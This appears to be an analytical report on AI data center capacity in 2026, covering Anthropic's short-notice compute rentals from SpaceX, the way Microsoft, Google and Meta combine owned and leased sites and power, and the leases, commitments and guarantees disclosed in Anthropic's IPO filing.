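Anthropic soon rented part of Colossus 2 as well. By June it was renting about 325,000 chips across the two sites for $1.25 billion a month, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter that compares the two companies' securities filings. That averages about $5.30 per chip per hour across several generations of Nvidia hardware.

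Anthropic's compute contracts with SpaceX grew quickly. In late September, 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), which drew on Reuters, put the maximum at $84.5 billion. A month later, Anthropic's prospectus gave a maximum of $120.5 billion, under agreements the companies signed and amended between May and October.

| Term | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price at full delivery | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion under two agreements |
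| Maximum total | About $45 billion | $120.5 billion |
| Planned end | May 2029 | During 2029 |
| Earliest notice by either side | After three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

Anthropic expects full delivery in December 2026. It could leave one agreement no earlier than early April 2027 and the other no earlier than the end of May. Six months at the full rate, from December through May, would cost $18.6 billion, about 15% of the maximum. Anthropic would pay the rest only if both companies chose to continue.

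This contract is unusual for so much capacity, since neoclouds typically want several years of take-or-pay commitments. SpaceX has large rocket and satellite businesses and its own AI models, so it can more easily accept a customer that may leave.

Musk said that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. SpaceX then cited the short term when the Securities and Exchange Commission asked why it had not filed the agreements as exhibits, replying that either side could leave on 90 days' notice and that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". SpaceX had a reason to say this, because a company must file contracts on which its business substantially depends.

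The claim is partly convincing, because SpaceX has found other customers. Google has bought capacity, and Reflection AI, a startup, agreed to pay $150 million a month through 2029 (Constantin, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*, 2026). In September, SpaceX signed an unnamed customer at $1.11 billion a month from December 1 (The News International, *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer*, 2026).

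Replacing Anthropic would still be difficult. In the third quarter, $5.03 billion of SpaceX's revenue, or 34.5%, came from a customer it calls "Customer B", which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. At full delivery, Anthropic will pay almost three times as much per month as the new unnamed customer.

The short notice period is risky for Anthropic too. SpaceX could take back the chips for Grok or offer them to a higher bidder, and Anthropic would have 90 days to replace capacity that takes years to build. But the same clause lets Anthropic leave when cheaper long-term capacity arrives. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) predicts that Anthropic will drop SpaceX first among its suppliers, because short-term computing costs more and has already reduced Anthropic's margins.

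### Why SpaceX rented to a rival

SpaceX explained the deal in its prospectus as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. By then SpaceX was moving its own training to Colossus 2.

Bloomberg reported a less flattering reason for the rental, summarized in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceX had tried to link Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than 10 miles away, but delays in the connection made it hard to use them together for Grok. Colossus 1 also had aging network equipment and a mixture of chips.

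Mixing chip types slows down large training runs, because the chips repeatedly share results and the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones. It matters much less for answering customers' requests, because a small group of similar chips can handle each request separately. Anthropic planned to use the capacity mainly for answering requests, so Colossus 1 may have been more useful to Anthropic than to its owner.

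Colossus 1 may also have a mix of chips because xAI built it so quickly. The company filled it in stages with whatever H100, H200 and GB200 chips it could get. Colossus 2 uses newer and more uniform hardware.

Money is the more likely reason SpaceX also rented out part of Colossus 2, which technical trouble does not explain. SpaceX's AI business lost $2.47 billion from operations in the first quarter of 2026, and Anthropic's initial rate alone would bring in $3.75 billion a quarter. SpaceX was already bearing the cost of many of the chips, so a large part of that income would reduce the loss.

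### What ownership was worth

xAI gained time by owning its sites. No landlord could refuse the turbines, and no lender had to approve a lease before work began. xAI could also change its power supply as it went, moving from a small grid connection to turbines, batteries and a substation. Oracle, waiting for a pipeline in New Mexico, has had much less room to improvise.

The early start also gave SpaceX scarce computing capacity to sell when Anthropic ran short. SpaceX's AI business spent $20.5 billion on capital projects between January 2025 and March 2026. At $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic would pay that much in a little over 16 months, well within the useful life of the chips. This comparison leaves out operating costs and everything xAI spent on Colossus 1 in 2024, but the return still looks good if the customers stay.

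The investment has done less well as a way to build better models. xAI built Colossus to train Grok, but within two years SpaceX had rented the whole first site to a competitor. While renting out its own capacity, SpaceX's AI business also buys computing from outside cloud companies under multi-year contracts it cannot cancel.

If a court shuts down the Southaven turbines, SpaceX, as the owner, would have to find other power for Colossus 2 or leave expensive chips idle. Anthropic would lose computing time, but it owns none of the chips, turbines or buildings. After the first months of 2027, it can also give notice and leave.

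## Microsoft, Google and Meta: owners that also rent

Microsoft, Google and Meta own far more data centers than xAI and can borrow much more cheaply than OpenAI, yet all three also rent. They can rent space at a site that already has power or is due to get it first, which helps because they cannot pay a utility to finish a substation sooner. None of them publishes what share of its AI capacity it rents, so outsiders have to estimate it from contracts and spending.

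### Microsoft's idle chips

In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that the company could have AI chips in inventory with nowhere to plug them in, and that this was already his problem. "I don't have warm shells to plug into," he said, using another term for powered shells, according to Redmond Magazine (2025).

Nadella did not say how many chips were idle. Techzine's *Satya Nadella* notes that he was answering a question about a possible surplus of computing, so he had some reason to stress the shortage. But idle chips are embarrassing for a cloud company to admit, and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, was telling investors something similar. In summer 2025 she expected shortages to ease during the financial year that began that July. By October she was saying "We know we're behind", according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), a publication that follows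 the company.

Microsoft had slowed its own expansion not long before. In March 2025 analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that it had abandoned about 2 GW of planned data centers in the United States and Europe, and that Google and Meta had taken over some of the space. Redmond Magazine suggests that Microsoft slowed down because it could not get power, but the analysts thought it had more capacity coming than it expected to need.

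I find the analysts' explanation more convincing. *Microsoft Slowed AI Spending. Now It's Playing Catchup* (The Information, 2026) reports that Microsoft's energy team had secured 9 GW of sites with grid power early in the AI boom, more than its rivals. A company with that much power secured can still run out of warm shells, because each building takes one to two years to build. If Microsoft paused projects in late 2024 and early 2025, it would have started to run short of buildings around the time Nadella spoke.

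By April 2026, Microsoft was trying to catch up by taking large sites in Texas and West Virginia that would run on natural gas, including the Abilene expansion that OpenAI had turned down. It was also opening its own capacity quickly. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that the company added 31 data centers and about 1 GW in the quarter that ended in June, and had doubled its total capacity in two years. Capital spending that quarter was $41 billion. About two-thirds went to short-lived equipment, mainly chips, and the rest to long-lived assets such as data centers and leases.

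Outsiders will now find it harder to see how much Microsoft leases. Its capital spending includes finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases, but not operating leases, which they treat more like rent. A lease usually counts as a finance lease if it covers most of the building's useful life. In July 2026 Microsoft raised its estimate of that life from 15 years to 25. A 15-year lease used to cover the whole life and now covers 60% of it, so more of Microsoft's future leases will be operating leases. Its reported capital spending could fall even if it rents the same amount of space.

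### Microsoft's neocloud contracts

Microsoft also buys computing from neoclouds. It describes this as part of a flexible approach that combines its own data centers with leased space and outside providers. But in autumn 2026, Hood told investors that late deliveries from neoclouds had held down Microsoft's spending on AI infrastructure, and she cut the forecast for the year by $5 billion.

Microsoft did not name the late suppliers. The data firm Aterio used satellite images to identify two likely ones, IREN and Nebius, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report.

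| Seller | Contract with Microsoft | Problem | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius | $17.4 billion for capacity in New Jersey | About 140 MW may slip to 2027 | Permits for on-site power |
| IREN | $9.7 billion for four data centers in Texas | One opened late and another may miss the end of 2026 | Equipment shortage at the first; no cooling or backup generators visible at the other on October 21 |
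| Nscale | Microsoft reduced the deal in October 2026 | Capacity would not arrive on time | Late power |

The delays also affect companies other than neoclouds. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that by mid-2026 developers had started construction on only half of the sites due to open by the end of the year. Even a fast build takes about 12 months, so almost none of the other half can open on time.

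The $5 billion cut is small for a company that expected to spend more than $50 billion in one quarter. It also means Microsoft pays for much of this capacity only when it arrives, which is a good reason for a rich company to rent. But Microsoft still loses time while it waits, and it turned to neoclouds because it was short of powered buildings.

### Nebius in New Jersey

Nebius, an AI cloud company based in Amsterdam, supplies Microsoft from a site in Vineland, New Jersey, about 40 miles from Philadelphia. A French company, DataOne, builds and operates the data center. Nebius is the tenant and owns the chips.

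Nebius has leased the site for ten years, but Microsoft has agreed to buy computing for five, according to Cleanview's *Nebius Vineland*. Nebius will therefore need a renewal or another customer for the second half of its lease, when the original chips will be old.

Microsoft paid Nebius $6.96 billion in advance, about 40% of the contract's base value. Converge Digest's *Nebius Inks $17.4B Deal with Microsoft for AI Infrastructure* reports that Nebius planned to fund the project from the contract's cash flow and from loans secured against the contract. Microsoft is using its cheap capital to help a smaller company build, in return for computing capacity it hopes to get sooner. Nebius has to deliver the capacity in nine batches during 2025 and 2026. If a batch is late and Nebius cannot supply equivalent capacity from elsewhere after a grace period, Microsoft can cancel that batch, but it would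 then have to recover any advance payment for it.

The site was designed for up to 300 MW of IT power but gets only about 5 MW from the grid. DataOne originally planned to supply the rest with 36 gas engines, totaling about 400 MW, from the Norwegian manufacturer Bergen. Bergen photographed the first four being loaded for shipment in December 2025, but the plan stalled because DataOne could not get an air permit.

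One problem was a neighboring Corning glass factory, which already had a permit as a major source of pollution. New Jersey's environmental regulator questioned whether the factory and the data center were under common control. If it treated them as one source, DataOne would need a federal major-source permit, with public hearings and Environmental Protection Agency review. Cleanview estimates that this could add one or two years. State law also lets the regulator refuse permits in places with many low-income or minority residents, such as Vineland.

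In May 2026 Nebius replaced the engines with fuel cells from Bloom Energy in a $2.6 billion deal. Bloom told the city's planning board that its fuel cells emit so little that they need no state air permit (WHYY's *Vineland data center makes case for on-site power generation during 6-hour hearing*). The board approved the plan, including a tank for liquefied natural gas (WHYY's *Vineland planning board approves 2nd phase of 300-megawatt data center plan*). But the city issued two stop-work orders, alleging that work on the tank and the fuel cells had begun without its approval (WHYY's *City of Vineland, N.J. issues stop-work order to parts of data center*).

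The fuel cells may also be too small to power the full site. They have 328 MW of installed capacity, of which Bloom guarantees about 250 MW. Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* (2026) assumes the site needs 1.4 MW of facility power for each megawatt of IT power. At that ratio, 250 MW would support about 180 MW of computing, well short of 300 MW.

### What was running in Vineland

Nebius says it delivered Microsoft's first batch in November 2025 and the second in February 2026, both on time. The physical evidence is unclear. In mid-December the building was unfinished, and half of the chillers for the first 50 MW were missing. State inspectors who visited that month saw no gas generators. In March the Financial Times published thermal images showing no heat coming from the data center, although neighbors were recording a constant hum.

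Epoch AI estimates that 50 MW of IT power was in use from early 2026. It bases this on the cooling equipment and DataOne's own statements, which don't show where the electricity came from. The first batch may have been small enough to run on the grid connection, or Nebius may have supplied that batch from another site.

On July 29 inspectors found gas generators at the site, and in August a Floodlight drone filmed at least 45 of 62 generators running, according to *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law’*. None had a permit, and DataOne had not applied for one. If 50 MW of IT power requires 70 MW of facility power and the grid supplies 5 MW, each of the 62 generators would need to produce a little over 1 MW, which is plausible for a machine the size of a truck trailer.

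In September New Jersey fined DataOne more than $1 million, according to WHYY's *Vineland data center fined $1M for operating natural gas generators without permit* (2026). The state called it by far its largest action against a data center. Microsoft's contract is worth an average of about $9.5 million a day to Nebius over five years, so the fine equals less than three hours of that income. As with xAI's turbines in Memphis, an order to switch off the generators would matter much more than the fine.

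In November 2026 a German market report, *Bauverzug* (2026), attributed the delay in Nebius's capacity to missing power connections. Aterio gives a more specific account, in which DataOne first failed to get permission for the engines, then faced new delays getting the fuel cells approved. The original schedule left no time for either setback. In September 2025, when the main power plant had no permit, Nebius signed the Microsoft contract and promised the first batch within about two months.

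### Google buys a power developer

Google has taken more direct control of its power supply than Microsoft has. In December 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, agreed to buy Intersect (formerly Intersect Power), which develops renewable energy and data center infrastructure. The Information reported the price as $4.75 billion. Alphabet also agreed to take on debt and said it expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2026.

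Google was mainly buying a development team, land and unfinished projects, because Intersect's operating plants in Texas and its business in California were to go to a separate company backed by Intersect's other investors. Alphabet said Intersect would have 10.8 GW of power online or in development by 2028, but "in development" can include projects that are years from producing electricity.

The first site to combine both companies' work is in Haskell County, Texas, where Google is building a data center beside a new solar and battery plant. Typically, Google would contract to buy the output of a solar farm that delivers its electricity to the grid. The data center would need its own grid connection, often far from the farm and on a different schedule. The solar farm could open on time while the data center was still waiting for a substation.

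If Google owns the developer, it can plan the data center and the power plant together. It can choose land that fits both, order transformers for both, and move equipment from a stalled project to one that can use it sooner. It also gets any places in the grid connection queue that Intersect's projects already hold. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the purchase would let Google build new power generation in step with its data centers.

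Owning a developer does not let Google skip grid studies or get permits more easily. Solar and wind farms also take 18 to 36 months to build, so projects Intersect had not started before the deal will probably contribute little before 2028. But the price is modest compared with what Google could lose by waiting. Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros, who covers power at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Latitude Media that a gigawatt of AI data center costs about $50 billion to build. Google paid less than a tenth of that for a company that could affect when several gigawatts come online.

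Ontiveros considers Google the most sophisticated of the large cloud companies on energy. It has big trading desks and signed agreements to reduce its demand when the grid is strained, including one with Indiana Michigan Power, the utility that supplies Amazon's campus at New Carlisle. Such agreements can get a site connected sooner.

Google's interest in generation also depends on how much new power the grid will get, which is unsettled. Ontiveros expects American data centers to add tens of gigawatts of demand a year, and he thinks new power plants on the grid will fall far short of that. He says developers often report that a utility promised up to a gigawatt by 2027, then changed the offer to 100 MW in 2029, with the rest as late as 2042. The utility usually pays no penalty. The podcast's host, the energy investor Shayle Kann, expects much more new generation, perhaps 30 to 35 GW a year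 that planners could count on at peak demand. He thinks wires and substations are the tighter limit. Intersect would help Google in either case, but most of its value is in well-connected land if Kann is right, while the power plants matter more if Ontiveros is.

In January 2026 the White House and several governors also tried to make technology companies build more power plants. A company that already owns a power developer can respond more easily than one that has to hire or buy a team.

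Google still rents capacity from SpaceX. SpaceX's sites near Memphis were already running, whereas Intersect cannot supply power for a customer who wants chips this month.

### Meta's tents in Ohio

Meta has tried more unusual ways to get power quickly. It has no large cloud business, so it does not have to promise outside customers constant availability. Ontiveros says this lets it build data centers with little or no backup power, for example 10 MW of generators for a 100 MW building. A normal cloud data center would have enough generators to run everything through an outage. Leaving them out saves money and avoids another long wait for equipment.

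Meta is building a training cluster called Prometheus near Columbus, Ohio. Some of its chips are in structures that SemiAnalysis calls tents, which go up much faster than ordinary buildings. The tents stand on Meta's land between two existing data centers, one that Meta owns and one that it leases. Each data center already had a substation connected to the utility. Meta did not have time to build a third substation, so it ran new medium-voltage lines from those two to the tents.

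This gave the tents power without a new grid connection, but the transmission line could deliver no more than before. Data centers rarely draw all the power they are entitled to, and Meta was using the remainder. Ontiveros expects Meta to have to turn some computers down when all the buildings are busy on a hot day. He describes the arrangement as temporary because Meta is adding on-site gas plants with Titan turbines, from the same manufacturer that supplied some of Abilene's turbines.

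The leased building was important here because it came with a substation. Meta's own land would have been much less useful without it.

Meta had said that Prometheus would open in 2026. AEP Ohio, the local utility, warned that new data centers could wait until the end of 2031 for a connection, which would have been far too late.

### New gas plants and outside money in Louisiana

Meta chose a slower and more conventional source of power for Hyperion, a larger campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In August 2025 the state's regulator allowed the local utility, Entergy, to build three gas plants totaling about 2.3 GW, mainly to serve Meta. Entergy planned to open two in 2028 and the third in 2029.

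State law helps explain the difference between the two sites. In Ohio, utilities deliver electricity but generally do not own power plants, so AEP Ohio could not simply build some for Meta. In Louisiana, Entergy generates and delivers power and can recover the cost of an approved plant through its rates. Meta could therefore leave much of the work of finding turbines and gas to Entergy, which does this routinely.

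In return, Meta had to accept the utility's timetable and a long contract. Its agreement with Entergy runs for 15 years, while a gas plant can last 30 or more. Entergy's other customers could have to pay for the plants if Meta leaves when the contract ends and no large customer replaces it.

In October 2025, Meta formed a $27 billion venture to develop the campus with Blue Owl, an outside investor that also helped fund Abilene. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. Meta leases the buildings for an initial four years, with options to extend, and said the short initial lease gave it flexibility.

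Meta could have paid for Hyperion itself, but the venture lets it keep cash for chips and leave most of the buildings' cost off its balance sheet. Meta still bears some of the risk. If it leaves during the first 16 years of operation and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta has to make up part of the difference. Meta can provide this guarantee itself, whereas OpenAI needed Nvidia to give a similar one for its planned campus in Pike County, Ohio.

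Meta also buys cloud capacity. In November 2025, Nebius announced a five-year contract with Meta worth about $3 billion (Nebius, 2025). A later five-year deal is worth up to $27 billion, according to S&P Global (2026), which puts Nebius's long-term contracts at more than $45 billion in total. Meta and Microsoft account for nearly all of that. Both companies therefore rely on the same small supplier to find sites and power, and a mistake at Nebius could delay both.

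| Company | What it owns | What it rents | Main date pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Large fleet of its own | Long building leases; Nebius, IREN and Nscale | Chips arrived before powered buildings |
| Google | Large fleet; agreed to buy Intersect | Some capacity from SpaceX | New generation and data centers need to open together |
| Meta | Ohio tents; 20% of the Louisiana venture | A neighboring Ohio building, the Louisiana buildings, Nebius | Ohio cluster due in 2026, years before new grid capacity |

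### Labs that compete with their own company's customers

Microsoft and Google each have an AI lab that needs the same powered buildings as their cloud customers. Ontiveros estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic now get about half of the data center capacity that Amazon and Microsoft build. Those customers have contracts, while an internal lab usually has only a budget and its executives' support.

Putting the lab first is also expensive. If Nebius's contract covers all 300 MW planned for Vineland, Microsoft is paying around $11.6 million a year for each megawatt of IT power. At that price, a cloud company that kept 100 MW for its own researchers would give up almost $1.2 billion a year in possible sales. In October 2025 Microsoft had a $392 billion backlog of signed contracts across all its products, up 51% in a year, so it could probably have sold that capacity easily.

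Nadella has nevertheless defended keeping some capacity for Microsoft's own use. He told investors that month that Microsoft has to fund its own research and models because they will set it apart in the long run, and that he felt better each time it turned some business away, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. Bloomberg reported the same month that the Nebius chips were meant for Microsoft's own teams, which were building language models and a consumer assistant. On that account, Microsoft rents for its own researchers partly so that it can sell more of what it owns. But its researchers then depend on a site with an unfinished power plant, while customers use data centers that are already running.

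Microsoft's interests are divided in another way because it owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, as O'Brien notes, and so can profit from the success of a customer that competes with its own models. Google has a similar conflict with Anthropic. It rents chips to Anthropic and has guaranteed Anthropic's data center leases, while its own lab needs capacity for Gemini.

Meta has no cloud customers competing with its AI lab for computing capacity, but the lab shares that capacity with the company's advertising systems and apps. The lab can also accept power that a cloud customer would refuse, such as a supply that must be cut on hot days.

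When a building is late, an outside customer may be able to cancel or claim damages, but a lab inside the company can't. However, executives can give the lab space in another building without negotiating a new contract, if they are willing to make a paying customer wait.

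## Anthropic in 2026: buildings leased early, chips committed later

Anthropic rents computing from Amazon in Indiana and from SpaceX near Memphis. In 2026 it also began leasing chips and data centers more directly, but it still owns very little. According to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year and, at the end of June, had about $321.4 billion in signed leases that had not yet begun.

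Both figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public share sale. Anthropic filed it on October 26 and amended it on November 2 and November 10. It is the most detailed public record of an AI lab's computing contracts. Investors can sue a company over false statements in a prospectus, so readers have more reason to trust these figures than the round numbers in most data center announcements.

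Anthropic blacked out many of the prices and capacity targets in the contracts it published, and some suppliers are not named. One is the cloud company Akamai, to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

### From cloud contracts to Anthropic Direct

Anthropic still gets a large part of its compute through cloud contracts. It has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by mid-2033. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates that these minimums average about $34 billion a year.

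Anthropic owes the minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. It can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the problem (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). Under Microsoft's contract, Anthropic can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. If a Microsoft site has no power, Anthropic loses time but does not have to pay for the missing computers.

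Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell AI models that compete with Anthropic's. Anthropic warned investors that the three companies could put their own computing needs first and learn about its plans from its orders, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

In November 2025, the month it signed with Microsoft, Anthropic announced an alternative, a $50 billion plan to develop data centers with the neocloud Fluidstack, beginning in Texas and New York. By June 2026 it had more than a dozen preliminary agreements to lease American data centers, totaling over 1 GW, according to Austin Globe's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*, which relays The Information.

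In August, Macquarie Asset Management and the Singaporean state investor GIC announced Theseus Infrastructure, a company that will develop data centers for Anthropic alone. The two investors will own the company and provide most of the equity, while Anthropic pays rent. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, notes that the partners named no sites, capacity or dates, so it is hard to know when Theseus will supply anything.

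Anthropic calls the new approach Anthropic Direct. Partners find the site and the power, then run the building, and Anthropic leases the chips inside it. The first such data center opened in 2026. Anthropic will be a tenant in these data centers, although some press reports describe it as setting up its own. The arrangement removes the intermediary cloud company and its profit margin.

Hut 8, a former bitcoin miner, is developing a campus in St. Francisville, Louisiana. Fluidstack will lease and operate the site, and Anthropic will supply TPUs, Google's AI chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the first phase will draw 330 MW, of which 245 MW will reach the computers, and should start in the second quarter of 2027.

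This arrangement exposes Anthropic to more of the risk that power arrives late. If electricity reaches St. Francisville six months late, Anthropic could already owe rent on the chips, depending on when the chip lease starts. Under a cloud contract, the cloud company would normally bear that cost.

### Committing to the building first

Anthropic told investors that it secures data center capacity early "while deferring larger accelerator investments". It commits to these AI chips once it has a clearer idea of how much computing it needs. Anthropic is doing this at many more sites than any lab had disclosed before.

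Anthropic starts so early because it has been short of computing capacity. It buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead of availability and admits that it has underestimated its needs. Demand for its coding and office products surprised the company in 2026, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

Leasing an empty building costs much less than leasing one full of chips. 22V Research (2026) puts a powered shell at about $2 million per megawatt per year, compared with about $16 million for recent deals in which the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda also supply Nvidia's newest chips. If Anthropic leased a 100 MW shell one year too early, the unused year would cost it about $200 million. With a full computing contract, that year would cost about $1.6 billion. These are an investment firm's estimates, but the gap is wide enough that leasing buildings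 first and committing to chips later would make sense even if the estimates were fairly inaccurate.

A building can go up within the lead time of 12 to 18 months, but a new grid connection in a crowded area takes far longer. Anthropic therefore needs sites where someone else started arranging the power long before.

Former bitcoin miners have many of these sites. Parekh describes how they bought grid-connected power rights that the big cloud companies had missed or turned down, at places such as old aluminum smelters and failed hydrogen plants. The miner Riot Platforms signed a $9 billion computing deal with Anthropic in August. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists a 20-year lease of about 401 MW at a Kentucky campus owned by another miner, TeraWulf, with delivery spread over 2027 and 2028.

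Core Scientific's delay at its old mining site in Denton, Texas, showed that a grid connection does not guarantee the building will be ready on time. Parekh reports that Anthropic has commitments for about 15 GW in total, but the newsletter Measured AI forecasts that only about 5 GW will be available in 2026. Most of the rest depends on sites due to open in 2027 and 2028.

Changing chips late can mean rebuilding part of a data center, because chips differ in how much power each rack draws and how much liquid cooling it needs. Global Data Center Hub therefore overstates Anthropic's flexibility when it argues that the company's buildings can take whichever chips are available when the buildings are ready, because its models run on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD.

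Anthropic has not put off all of its chip commitments. According to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026), by October it had $161.2 billion of equipment leases with Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs. A later purchase of TPU capacity, for delivery between 2028 and 2031, is closer to a deferred commitment. Anthropic estimates that it will pay $125 billion to $150 billion for this capacity, depending on how much arrives, how it is deployed and at what price.

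### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

The table's figures through October come from Global Data Center Hub. Those from the amendments come from Cape Fear Advisors and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

| Date or period | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | Fixed or minimum purchase commitments | $54.6 billion |
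| December 31, 2025 | Leases signed but not begun | $50.2 billion |
| January–June 2026 | Capital spending | $482 million |
| January–June 2026 | Computing and infrastructure expense | $8.9 billion |
| June 30, 2026 | Fixed or minimum purchase commitments | $265.6 billion |
| June 30, 2026 | Leases signed but not begun | $321.4 billion |
| After June 30, in the October 26 filing | Further minimum obligations | About $245 billion |
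| July–September 2026 | Computing bought under short-term commitments | $5.0 billion |
| November 2 amendment | Total purchase and lease obligations | $895.4 billion |
| November 2 amendment | Part of that total that is conditional or terminable | $213.8 billion |
| November 10 amendment | Total purchase and lease obligations | $900.9 billion |
| November 10 amendment | Part due by September 30, 2027 | $70.7 billion |
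| November 10 amendment | Part due before the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion |
| 2028–2031 | Estimated TPU purchase, left out of the October commitments table | $125–150 billion |

Several of these amounts overlap, so adding the rows would count some contracts twice. Press totals have the same problem. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story based on a confidential draft, covers only six partners. Forlini's $542 billion to $567 billion combines $417 billion of existing deals with the TPU estimate. Forlini dates the $417 billion to December 31, 2025, but that cannot be right because purchase commitments and leases not yet begun totaled only about $105 billion then.

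Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives a total of at least $475 billion for cloud purchases and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. "At least" is misleading because the $475 billion includes the maximum Anthropic could pay SpaceX, $120.5 billion, and Anthropic can cancel most of that.

The $900.9 billion is the best single figure for the size of Anthropic's plans, because Anthropic compiled it and it covers purchases and leases. But it runs through 2045, and almost a quarter of it may never come due.

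### Power for 20 years, chips for five

Some of Anthropic's power and site agreements have initial terms of 20 years, with payments that rise every year. If payments rose 3% a year, for example, the last year's payment would be about 75% higher than the first year's. Some of the agreements also have take-or-pay terms. Some planned sites will run on their own gas plants, and Anthropic will pay whatever the fuel costs.

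The Broadcom chip leases last five years, so a 20-year site will need about four rounds of chips. In these newer deals, Anthropic itself has made the kind of long commitment that Amazon made for it at New Carlisle.

A spike in the uncapped fuel cost would hurt Anthropic much less than having to pay for a site it no longer needed. A gigawatt of gas generation burns around 200 million cubic feet a day, so each extra dollar per thousand cubic feet adds about $73 million a year. If the price rose by $6, Anthropic would pay about $440 million more a year. That is under 3% of the $16 billion a year that a gigawatt of computing costs at 22V Research's price.

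Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a data center provider's contract to buy electricity. It publicly pledged to cover any rise in consumers' electricity prices that its data centers cause, including the cost of grid equipment. The pledge has no obvious limit, though it would be hard to prove how much of a price rise came from one company's data centers.

Global Data Center Hub thinks the power could not be financed without these terms, since a gas plant needs a customer who will keep paying for decades. It adds that lenders have the chips as collateral if a chip lease fails, but have no similar protection with a gas plant built for Anthropic. That comparison is convincing for a plant with no grid connection. A connected plant in a region short of generation could sell its power to someone else, and would probably hold its value better than five-year-old chips.

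### Guarantees from Google and Broadcom

Few lenders would finance a 20-year building on the credit of a company founded in 2021, so Anthropic often relies on a supplier's credit as well as its own. According to Dina, Google has guaranteed $44 billion of data center rent, some of it for sites where Anthropic leases TPUs. If the tenant stops paying, Google has to pay the landlord. This guarantee lets the developer borrow more cheaply, as Oracle's lease did at Abilene.

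The chips have separate financing. Companies set up for the purpose borrow money, buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. One has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Dina, citing Bloomberg, describes a $35 billion loan for chips at five data centers but names Google as the backer. Broadcom and Google may be supporting different parts of the same deal.

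Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes what is probably the same borrowing in more detail. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged about $6 billion and $25 billion of senior notes, which are repaid first, and $4.5 billion of riskier notes. Broadcom backs the senior notes by promising to cover part of the shortfall if the chips turn out to be worth less than expected, so the lenders are relying mainly on Broadcom's credit.

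Forkast puts the total debt of such vehicles at $71 billion and mentions a preliminary $36 billion deal structured the same way. Since $35 billion and $36 billion add up to $71 billion, the total probably includes borrowing that had not yet closed.

Broadcom also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion for chip rent. Anthropic can pay its quarterly rent with notes instead of cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a breach, and the interest is added to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic left a $1 billion note unpaid for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion at the lower rate. That is expensive for a company with plenty of cash, so the notes are more useful as a reserve than as a normal way to pay.

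Late power could also delay some of Anthropic's financing. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion more in $5 billion steps, which become available as computing capacity reaches agreed milestones. If a site opened late, Anthropic could miss both the computing capacity and the next $5 billion. Google's offer of up to $20 billion depends on both Anthropic's revenue and conditions in other companies' computing contracts.

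These guarantees tie Anthropic more closely to suppliers it wanted to depend on less. They also concentrate risk, because Google and Broadcom would most likely have to pay when demand for AI was weak and their own chip sales were falling. But Google, unlike an ordinary guarantor, could use the TPU buildings itself.

### Contracts that depend on someone else's financing

Of the $895.4 billion Anthropic reported on November 2, about $213.8 billion either carries termination rights or depends on conditions not yet met, usually the supplier obtaining financing, a building or regulatory approval. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that only $4.3 billion of this is due by September 30, 2027, so most of the capacity is probably meant to arrive after that.

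Lambda's contract has the clearest condition, which ends $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment if Lambda cannot secure the lease on its facility. Nscale must make its best efforts to obtain financing, which is weaker than a promise to obtain it. AMD's agreement depends on pricing, financing and other terms.

These conditions protect Anthropic from paying for data centers that nobody builds, but they also make the capacity less certain. Anthropic added a warning in November that if its suppliers cannot borrow, the capacity may be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". A supplier can therefore fail to meet a condition because lenders have become nervous about data centers, even when Anthropic still has plenty of customers.

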